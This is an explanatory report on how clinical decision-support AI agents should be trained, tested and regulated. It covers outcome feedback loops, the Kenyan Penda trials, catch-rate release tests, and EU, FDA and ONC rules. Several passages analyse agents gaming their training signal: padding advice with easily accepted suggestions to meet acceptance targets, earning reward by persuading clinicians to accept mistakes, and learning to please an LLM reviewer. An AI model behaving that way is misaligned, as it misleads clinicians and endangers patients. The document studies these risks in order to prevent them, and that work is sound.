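Suppose a model correctly warns that a patient is about to die, the doctors act on the warning, and the patient survives. The hospital's records now include a patient who had the warning signs and lived. A model retrained on many such records, without information about why the patients survived, will underestimate how dangerous those signs are. Adam and colleagues simulated the reverse loop, in which acting on a wrong prediction makes it come true.

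Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this effect in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022). The study used 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston and later appeared in Annals of Internal Medicine, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. The figures below come from the 2022 preprint.

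One experiment used Boston records to predict deaths after admission to intensive care. The researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on the first and applied it to the second. They then relabeled as survivors some of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, as if doctors had saved them, and retrained the model. Even when doctors saved only 5% of these patients, one round of retraining cut the area under the curve from 0.82 to 0.74. With the cut-off set to catch 90% of deaths, false alarms rose from 56% of survivors to 73%. Some of this decline in performance may come from the simulation's other assumption, that doctors would neglect 1% of the patients correctly predicted to survive and that these patients would die.

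A model can also damage the training data for a different model. In a second experiment, Vaid and colleagues simulated a tool that helped doctors prevent kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When doctors prevented half of the kidney injuries that the first tool correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. The new model's area under the curve fell only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.83, but the share of survivors it wrongly flagged as likely to die rose from 37% to 46%.

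The team tried marking the patients whose care a prediction had changed, or removing them before retraining. Neither method fully restored the models' performance. Both require the hospital to know which patients these were, and Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking them.

An agent that recommends treatments has an advantage here if the log stores both the recommendation and what the doctors did, because a patient who survives after treatment then counts as evidence for the treatment, not as evidence that the warning was false. But this works only if similar patients went untreated, and there will be fewer of those as more doctors follow the advice. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, list biased feedback from outcomes among the problems that still lack agreed methods. At their own hospital, readmissions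 may have fallen relative to a model's predictions in the last year of data, which they say could mean either that care had improved or that the model had become less accurate.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Outcomes can also make a harmful model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that using a model can harm some patients while its ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients stays the same or improves.

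Suppose doctors give radiotherapy to 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours, while 70% of those with slow-growing tumours survive with or without it. A model trained on these patients correctly predicts survival of 40% and 70%. Doctors see the lower figure, decide that radiotherapy isn't worth the burden for those patients, and stop giving it to them.

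Twenty more patients in every 100 with fast-growing tumours now die within six months. Yet the model's area under the curve rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. The model now overestimates survival for fast-growing tumours, predicting 40% when the true figure is 20%. If developers retrain it to correct this, the new version will accurately predict the lower survival that the old version helped to cause.

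Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model's predictions are well calibrated both before and after deployment, the model is useless for making decisions, because it can't have changed the outcomes. So a hospital that checks only whether predictions still match outcomes may approve a harmful model or reject a helpful one. The doctors in the example needed to know how much longer patients would live with radiotherapy than without it.

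### What happened in Kenya

Penda's two studies are unusual in combining clinicians' responses, expert judgments and patient outcomes for nearly the same tool.

In Korom and colleagues' study, half the clinicians at 15 clinics could see AI Consult's alerts. The software also ran silently for the others, so Penda could compare how often each group finished a visit with a red alert still unresolved. At first, both groups' rates were 35–40%. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. That group's rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%.

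This is close to an acceptance measure, because a clinician can improve it by changing the plan until the model stops flagging problems. Independent evidence suggests that following the advice more often did improve care here. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed 5,666 visits. In the first month, treatment errors were 4% less common with the tool, a difference that could have been chance. The 13% reduction mentioned earlier came only after the coaching began. Penda also fixed slow software during that first month, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

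Physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down. By the end of the study, notes were typically about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better record-keeping.

The randomised trial that followed enrolled 9,691 patients. Agweyu and colleagues measured treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and kept calling those they couldn't reach. They lost contact with only 90 patients, a large improvement over the earlier study. Two physicians then judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

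Officers at least partly followed most of the 1,000 red alerts that the expert panel reviewed, but the panel considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice justified in only 284 cases. Experts rated both the recorded diagnosis (adjusted odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan as appropriate more often in the tool group. But several specific tasks showed no clear improvement, including correct antibiotic use, new diagnoses of high blood pressure and referrals for malnourished children. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

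The earlier treatment failure rates, 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, represent 102 and 94 patients. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, treated 23% of the tool group but only 9% of the control group.

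The trial's best estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. It was designed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, or 10 per 1,000, so it could easily have missed a benefit half that size. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the tool group and 17 in the control group. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

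Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so it could in principle see that many patients in just over four months. But the data would show only whether having the tool is better than not having it. An outcome reward would require a similar comparison for every common type of recommendation, repeated after any update that changed the advice.

### Rewarding the estimated treatment effect

A more refined reward uses the difference that a treatment is expected to make, not the outcome itself. If ŷ(x, a) is the predicted outcome for a patient with record x after treatment a, and a₀ is a cautious reference treatment, the reward is

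R = ŷ(x, a) − ŷ(x, a₀)

An agent would receive no reward for recommending an ordinary treatment to a patient who was going to recover anyway. In the radiotherapy example, it would receive a reward of 0.2 for recommending treatment for a fast-growing tumour and 0 for a slow-growing one, although patients with slow-growing tumours live longer.

Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, built a system with this kind of reward. One model predicts the immediate outcome of each treatment. Another, a "digital twin", simulates how the patient's condition would change. The agent learns first from past records and chooses only among treatments that are reasonably common for similar patients, which helps with the overlap assumption. It keeps learning in use, and an expert supplies a label when its five value estimates differ too much. Fixed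 rules block a recommendation if vital signs are out of range or the patient shouldn't have the drug.

Qin and colleagues report better results than standard methods, but only on 10,000 synthetic patients they generated, each with ten measurements and five possible treatments. The simulated doctors chose treatments according to the patient's recorded condition, so the data didn't contain the hidden reasons for treatment that make real records misleading. The outcome score was based mostly on whether vital signs moved towards a target, which is a surrogate for the patient's health. The team also tested the policies inside the same learned models of patients and outcomes that supplied the training reward. If those models had overestimated a treatment's effect, the agent would have learned to recommend it and the test would have counted that as a success. The results show that the parts of the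 system can work together, but they are little evidence that it would help a real patient.

### Reward, check or expert review

Developers can train an agent on patient outcomes, or reserve outcomes for checking an agent trained on another signal. They can also have experts judge the advice without knowing whether the clinician accepted it or what happened to the patient.

| Arrangement | What the agent learns from | Likely result for H and B | Main weakness |
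|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes as the reward | Estimated effects on patients | B, if the records include severity and there are enough patients | Slow, and sensitive to confounding |
| Outcomes as a held-out check | Clinicians' responses | H at first, and the check may or may not catch it | Finds a problem without correcting it |
| Blinded expert review | Experts' judgments of the advice | B, if the experts know the evidence and don't share the habit | Expensive, and experts often disagree |

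Singh and colleagues use outcomes as a held-out check. Because the agent never trains on the outcome measure, it can't learn to exploit the measure's flaws. But the check has to adjust for how ill patients were. In the table of 1,000 patients, H has the lower raw rate of bad outcomes, so an unadjusted check would approve an agent that always recommended H.

The check also gets weaker each time developers use it. Suppose a bad model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If developers retrain and test ten bad versions independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. They would need fresh outcomes for each test, which means waiting again.

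Expert review is much faster, and it can penalise a dangerous recommendation even if the patient was lucky and allow for several reasonable plans. For the lung-cancer study described earlier, Wang and colleagues had 20 senior physicians from six specialties write the standard for 40 unpublished cases before they saw any answers from the AI or the participants. Of the 240 resulting rules, 101 made an option acceptable only under certain conditions, and the panel also recorded where experts could reasonably disagree. An agent scored against these rules wouldn't lose marks just because it chose a different acceptable treatment from the patient's doctor.

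Disagreement between reviewers is a serious problem for a training signal. When two physicians in Korom and colleagues' study independently rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error had a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This corresponds to agreeing about 61% of the time, when chance alone would give about 50%. If reviewers' errors were independent, averaging ten reviewers' ratings would raise the reliability to about 0.74, but few developers could afford ten physicians for every recommendation.

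Language models would be cheaper reviewers. In the same study, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with one another. But AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 22% according to GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 13% according to physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians with the tool had revised their notes in response to a language model, which could lead a second language model to rate those notes too generously. An agent trained on such ratings could learn to get high ratings from the reviewing model, just as an acceptance reward teaches it to please clinicians.

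For most recommendations, blinded review by physicians seems the best available training standard, because reviewers can tell right advice from wrong long before patient outcomes are known. Outcomes are more useful as a check on a few common recommendations with large expected effects, such as starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, for which a hospital group could follow enough patients. Randomizing whether clinicians see the advice, then comparing their patients' outcomes, would avoid most of the confounding that made the AI Clinician's results hard to interpret.

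## Testing an updated agent before release

Expert review and patient outcomes can show whether advice is good, but not whether clinicians find the software usable. Acceptance data can help assess usability, so developers have reason to keep collecting it, but they need to avoid also using it to define good advice.

### Narrower jobs for acceptance data

Developers can use acceptance data to improve when and how advice appears. In the kidney-disease trial by Samal and colleagues, one doctor complained of getting the alert before meeting the patient. If many overrides have comments like that, developers can show the alert later in the visit without changing the advice. They should still test the new timing with some wrong recommendations mixed in, because a change that makes clinicians accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, may only have made them less critical.

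Developers can also use clinicians' responses to choose which cases experts review. In the earlier model, 59% of overridden advice was wrong, compared with 15% of all advice, so reviewers would find about four times as many errors in overrides as in the same number of randomly chosen cases. Reviewers who read only overrides would miss the errors that clinicians accepted, so they should also read a random sample of acceptances. The agent is then trained on the experts' verdicts, and clinicians' responses only determine which cases the experts read.

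Finally, developers can set a minimum acceptance rate. If clinicians accept only 20% of the advice, something is wrong with the advice or its presentation, and the developers should find out which before releasing the agent more widely. Above the minimum, a higher acceptance rate should not raise the agent's score. If it did, even with a small weight, the version that clinicians accepted more often would always score higher than an equally accurate one, whatever their reasons for accepting it.

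An agent can exceed a minimum acceptance rate by adding suggestions that clinicians readily accept. In the earlier example, clinicians accepted 98% of suggestions to renew a blood-pressure drug and 25% of suggestions to start an SGLT2 inhibitor. An agent that made equal numbers of each would have an acceptance rate of about 62%. Developers should therefore compare versions on the same mix of recommendations. They also shouldn't apply the minimum to each type of recommendation separately, since that would reintroduce suppression bias.

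### Five checks

Before release, developers can compare the update with the version already in use:

| Check | How to run it | Reason to refuse the update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Both versions answer the same cases, and experts score them without knowing which version they are reading | Accuracy falls, or the update makes dangerous mistakes that the old version didn't |
| Catch rate | Clinicians respond to seeded errors, presented as each version would present them | Clinicians catch fewer errors |
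| Disappearances | Both versions run on the same recent patients | Correct advice has gone, with no new evidence against it |
| Patient groups | Developers repeat the first three checks for each group | One group gets worse advice |
| Outcomes | Developers follow patients affected by earlier versions, for common recommendations | Patients do worse |

The accuracy cases should come from patients treated before the agent was deployed, or from those whose clinicians never saw its advice. Otherwise the notes may already contain the agent's conclusions, and the test would count it as correct for repeating them. Developers must also keep these cases out of the training data. When guidelines change, experts should revise the answers and score both versions of the agent again.

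An updated agent can be as accurate as the old version but make different mistakes. Suppose each version is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, but the update gets 40 cases wrong that the old version got right, and 40 right that the old version got wrong. The 40 new mistakes might include a fatal drug interaction. One possible cause is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a system overwrites what it had learned while it learns from new data. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022) warn in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* that this can make performance suddenly worse. Reviewers should read every case where the two versions differ.

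The old and updated versions of an agent should be tested on the same patients, because a change in patients can alter the results. Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses a model that predicts suicidal behaviour. Davis and colleagues report that in its first year, staff typically had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. In February 2021 that number jumped to 136, after the hospital started applying the model to a much broader population. Among the original kind of patient, it was still only 22. Someone who compared one version's results from January with another's from March could have blamed the software for the effect of a change in patients.

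The catch rate is the share of seeded errors that clinicians override or correct. Developers have to measure it with people, since it depends on the wording, the layout and the clinicians' habits as much as on the model. Before seeing any results, they should decide how large a fall in the catch rate they will tolerate. That limit largely determines how many responses the test needs. If both versions have a true catch rate of 60%, ruling out a fall of more than 10 percentage points takes roughly 180 responses to seeded errors for each version, and ruling out a fall of more than 5 points takes about 740. Responses from the same clinician tend to be alike, so the real numbers would be higher.

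Recommendations that the agent has stopped making need a separate check because a rare recommendation barely affects average accuracy. If patients who should start an SGLT2 inhibitor make up 2% of the cases, an agent could stop recommending the drug to all of them and its accuracy would fall by at most two percentage points. Its accuracy might not fall at all if it recommended referral to cardiology instead and the reviewers also considered that acceptable.

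Averages can hide losses for a group of patients in the same way. Suppose accuracy starts at 85% for everyone, then rises to 86% for a group that makes up 80% of patients and falls to 81% for the rest. The overall figure is still 85%. Davis and colleagues call this divergence fairness drift, and say that health systems have no agreed guidance on when to pause a tool because of it. Small hospitals may also have too few patients in a group to tell a real decline from noise. Davis and colleagues suggest that these hospitals could monitor models together through the networks that already exchange their records.

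Outcomes usually arrive too late to help decide whether to release an update, for the reasons given in the last section. They are more useful for deciding whether to withdraw a version that has performed badly.

### An update that should be refused

Suppose an update raises acceptance from 88% to 93%. Accuracy is 85% for both versions, and the catch rate falls from 60% to 45%. If clinicians catch the agent's real mistakes as often as they catch seeded ones, these illustrative figures imply the following:

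| Per 1,000 recommendations | Current version | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 820 | 847.5 |
| Wrong and accepted | 60 | 82.5 |
| Correct and overridden | 30 | 2.5 |
| Wrong and overridden | 90 | 67.5 |

The agent makes as many mistakes as before, but the clinician accepts 22.5 more of them, an increase of more than a third. Wrong advice makes up 15% of all the advice but 45% of the 50 extra acceptances.

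Clinicians also accept 27.5 more correct recommendations after the update. The update does more good than harm only if c is below about 1.2 (27.5/22.5), where c is again the harm from a wrong action divided by the gain from a right one. That might hold for duplicate blood tests, but it is hard to believe for an agent that also prescribes drugs. The 27.5 also probably overstates the benefit, because some of those patients would have got the right treatment anyway.

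The last two rows of the table give another reason to refuse. Under the update, clinicians are rejecting wrong advice in 67.5 of the remaining 70 overrides. If the developers kept training on acceptance, the agent would therefore earn almost all its further reward by persuading clinicians to accept mistakes.

A fall of 15 points could be chance in a small test. With 200 responses to seeded errors for each version, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25 points, which is enough to refuse the release. With 50 responses for each version, the interval would include zero, and the developers should collect more responses before they release the update.

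The developers could reject this version and still keep some of the work behind it. They could combine the new model with the old wording and layout, then repeat the test. If the catch rate returned to 60%, the new wording or layout probably caused the drop.

### Locked versions and continuous learning

This test depends on the agent staying the same throughout. Developers of a locked system release a new fixed version only every few months, which leaves enough time for the test. A hospital might need weeks to collect 200 responses to seeded errors, and an agent that learned continuously would change during that time.

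Hatherley and Sparrow point out that if each hospital's copy of a continuously learning system learns from its own patients and staff, the copies will eventually give different advice for the same patient data. With monthly updates, twenty hospitals would have 240 versions a year to test, compared with 12 for a single shared agent.

Federated learning can prevent this. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only what the model has learned, so every site runs the same version. Hatherley and Sparrow note that the computing equipment may be too expensive for many clinics, and that a shared model may serve some groups of patients less well than a local one. Sharing also wouldn't remove suppression bias under an acceptance reward. If most clinicians across the network overrode a correct recommendation, the model would stop making it at every hospital.

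Clinicians have a new reason to override advice when the system keeps learning from their responses. Hatherley and Sparrow imagine doctors choosing what they enter to influence the system, much as people try to manage what Netflix recommends to them. A doctor might reject a reasonable suggestion because she doesn't want to see more like it, and the log would record her rejection as a judgment about this patient. Deliberate attacks also do more damage, because false data could affect everyone's advice from then on, whereas in a locked system it can corrupt individual outputs.

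The case for continuous learning is strongest when the system receives a quick, direct measurement of the outcome. Hatherley and Sparrow mention wearable or implanted devices that adapt to one person's body to predict seizures or low blood sugar. Such a device soon detects whether a predicted seizure happened, without relying on anyone's approval. An agent that recommends long-term drugs receives no such measurement.

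Locked systems, by contrast, go out of date. Davis and colleagues therefore want planned maintenance, though not necessarily full retraining. Retraining on recent patients can erase what the model learned from earlier data, and sometimes does no better than recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks without changing the rest of the model. They also want developers to tell clinicians what has changed. The developers of one surgical risk calculator in the United States use a banner to describe recent updates and ask for feedback, which is useful because clinicians may notice a failing tool before monitoring detects it.

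Periodic locked updates look clearly better than continuous updates for an agent trained using clinicians' responses. Developers can still collect data every day, and they can use a fixed rule to block a drug that regulators withdraw between releases.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest of any law to describing the problem. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. Providers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

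The paragraph seems to cover an agent that updates itself from clinicians' acceptances, since its recommendations influence the responses it learns from. It is less clear whether the paragraph also covers a locked agent that developers retrain twice a year on the same kind of responses. Each released version has stopped learning, but its recommendations still influence the responses used to train the next version, so the feedback loop is only slower.

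Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design and supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, especially when the systems give recommendations for people to act on. The article does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Awareness of the bias may not help much, since flawed advice lowered the scores even of the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI.

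Neither article applies to these systems yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including much of the decision-support software sold as a medical device.

### The FDA's guidance

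In the United States, the FDA's rules depend on whether the software is a medical device. The law exempts some software that gives recommendations to clinicians. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must be meant to let clinicians review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA explains how it interprets this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. In the revision, the FDA is less strict about software that offers a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate.

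An agent that reads a patient's record and proposes an SGLT2 inhibitor could well qualify for the exemption, which depends on whether the software is meant to let clinicians check the basis for a recommendation, not on how often they do. Training on acceptance could discourage clinicians from checking, but the agent could still qualify because the link to that basis would stay on the screen.

If the agent is a medical device, its developer can ask the FDA to approve future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks the developer to describe the intended changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Updates that follow the approved plan don't need a new application.

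The release test, with a minimum catch rate, would fit well into such a plan. But the guidance leaves much of the choice of measures to the developer, so a plan could rely on accuracy alone, and the update in the example would then pass. Hatherley and Sparrow sympathized with critics of an earlier version of this approach, which said little about how anyone would monitor changing systems in practice and suggested that manufacturers might do the monitoring themselves.

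### US rules on feedback data

One American regulation deals directly with clinicians' responses to advice. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards for certified health records. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having these records, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

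Under 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), certified software must let users give feedback on certain kinds of decision support and let selected staff export it in a machine-readable format. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) lists the minimum contents: the intervention, the action taken, any feedback from the user, the user's identity, the date and the location. The list doesn't include the patient's condition or later health, both of which Singh and colleagues would record. In *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), ONC expects the "action taken" to vary with the purpose of the advice, so two hospitals could export quite different records of the same behaviour.

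The feedback requirement covers only "evidence-based" decision support, which is a misleading term. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) defines it as tools that follow rules, and uses "predictive" for tools that rely on relationships learned from data. An agent trained on acceptances is predictive, so the rule doesn't require anyone to log responses to it. A developer could still train an agent on the exported responses to rule-based alerts, and the requirement sets no conditions on that.

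Until now, the same regulation has separately required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools and to support "source attributes", a standard set of facts about each model that is often called a model card. In December 2025 the office, then known as ASTP/ONC, proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropping the model cards (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2025).

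ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October 2026 and removes only 14 criteria. But it ends the model-card and risk-management requirements from 28 December, while keeping the feedback requirement for rule-based tools, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. It also replaces testing under a separate criterion, on safety-enhanced design, with a developer's statement of compliance. Certification will therefore still guarantee a log of responses to simple alerts, but will require less scrutiny of the models that might learn from such a log. ONC could propose its next rule before the end of 2026, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

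| Rule | Does it reach an acceptance-trained agent? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Yes, if the agent is high-risk and keeps learning in use | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, if it is high-risk | Postponed to the same dates |
| FDA change control plans | Only if it is a medical device and the developer chooses to have a plan | Available now |
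| ONC risk management and model cards | Yes, for predictive tools in certified records | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| ONC feedback data | No, it stops at logging responses to rule-based tools | Continues |

None of these rules requires a developer to measure whether clinicians catch the agent's mistakes, so an American hospital that wants this test will mostly have to ask for it in the contract. Legal 500 expects that many of the capabilities ONC no longer requires will also depend on contracts. Davis and colleagues warn that licences for commercial models may forbid a hospital from recalibrating or retraining them. The contract should therefore at least let the hospital see the test results before an update arrives and keep the old version if the update fails.
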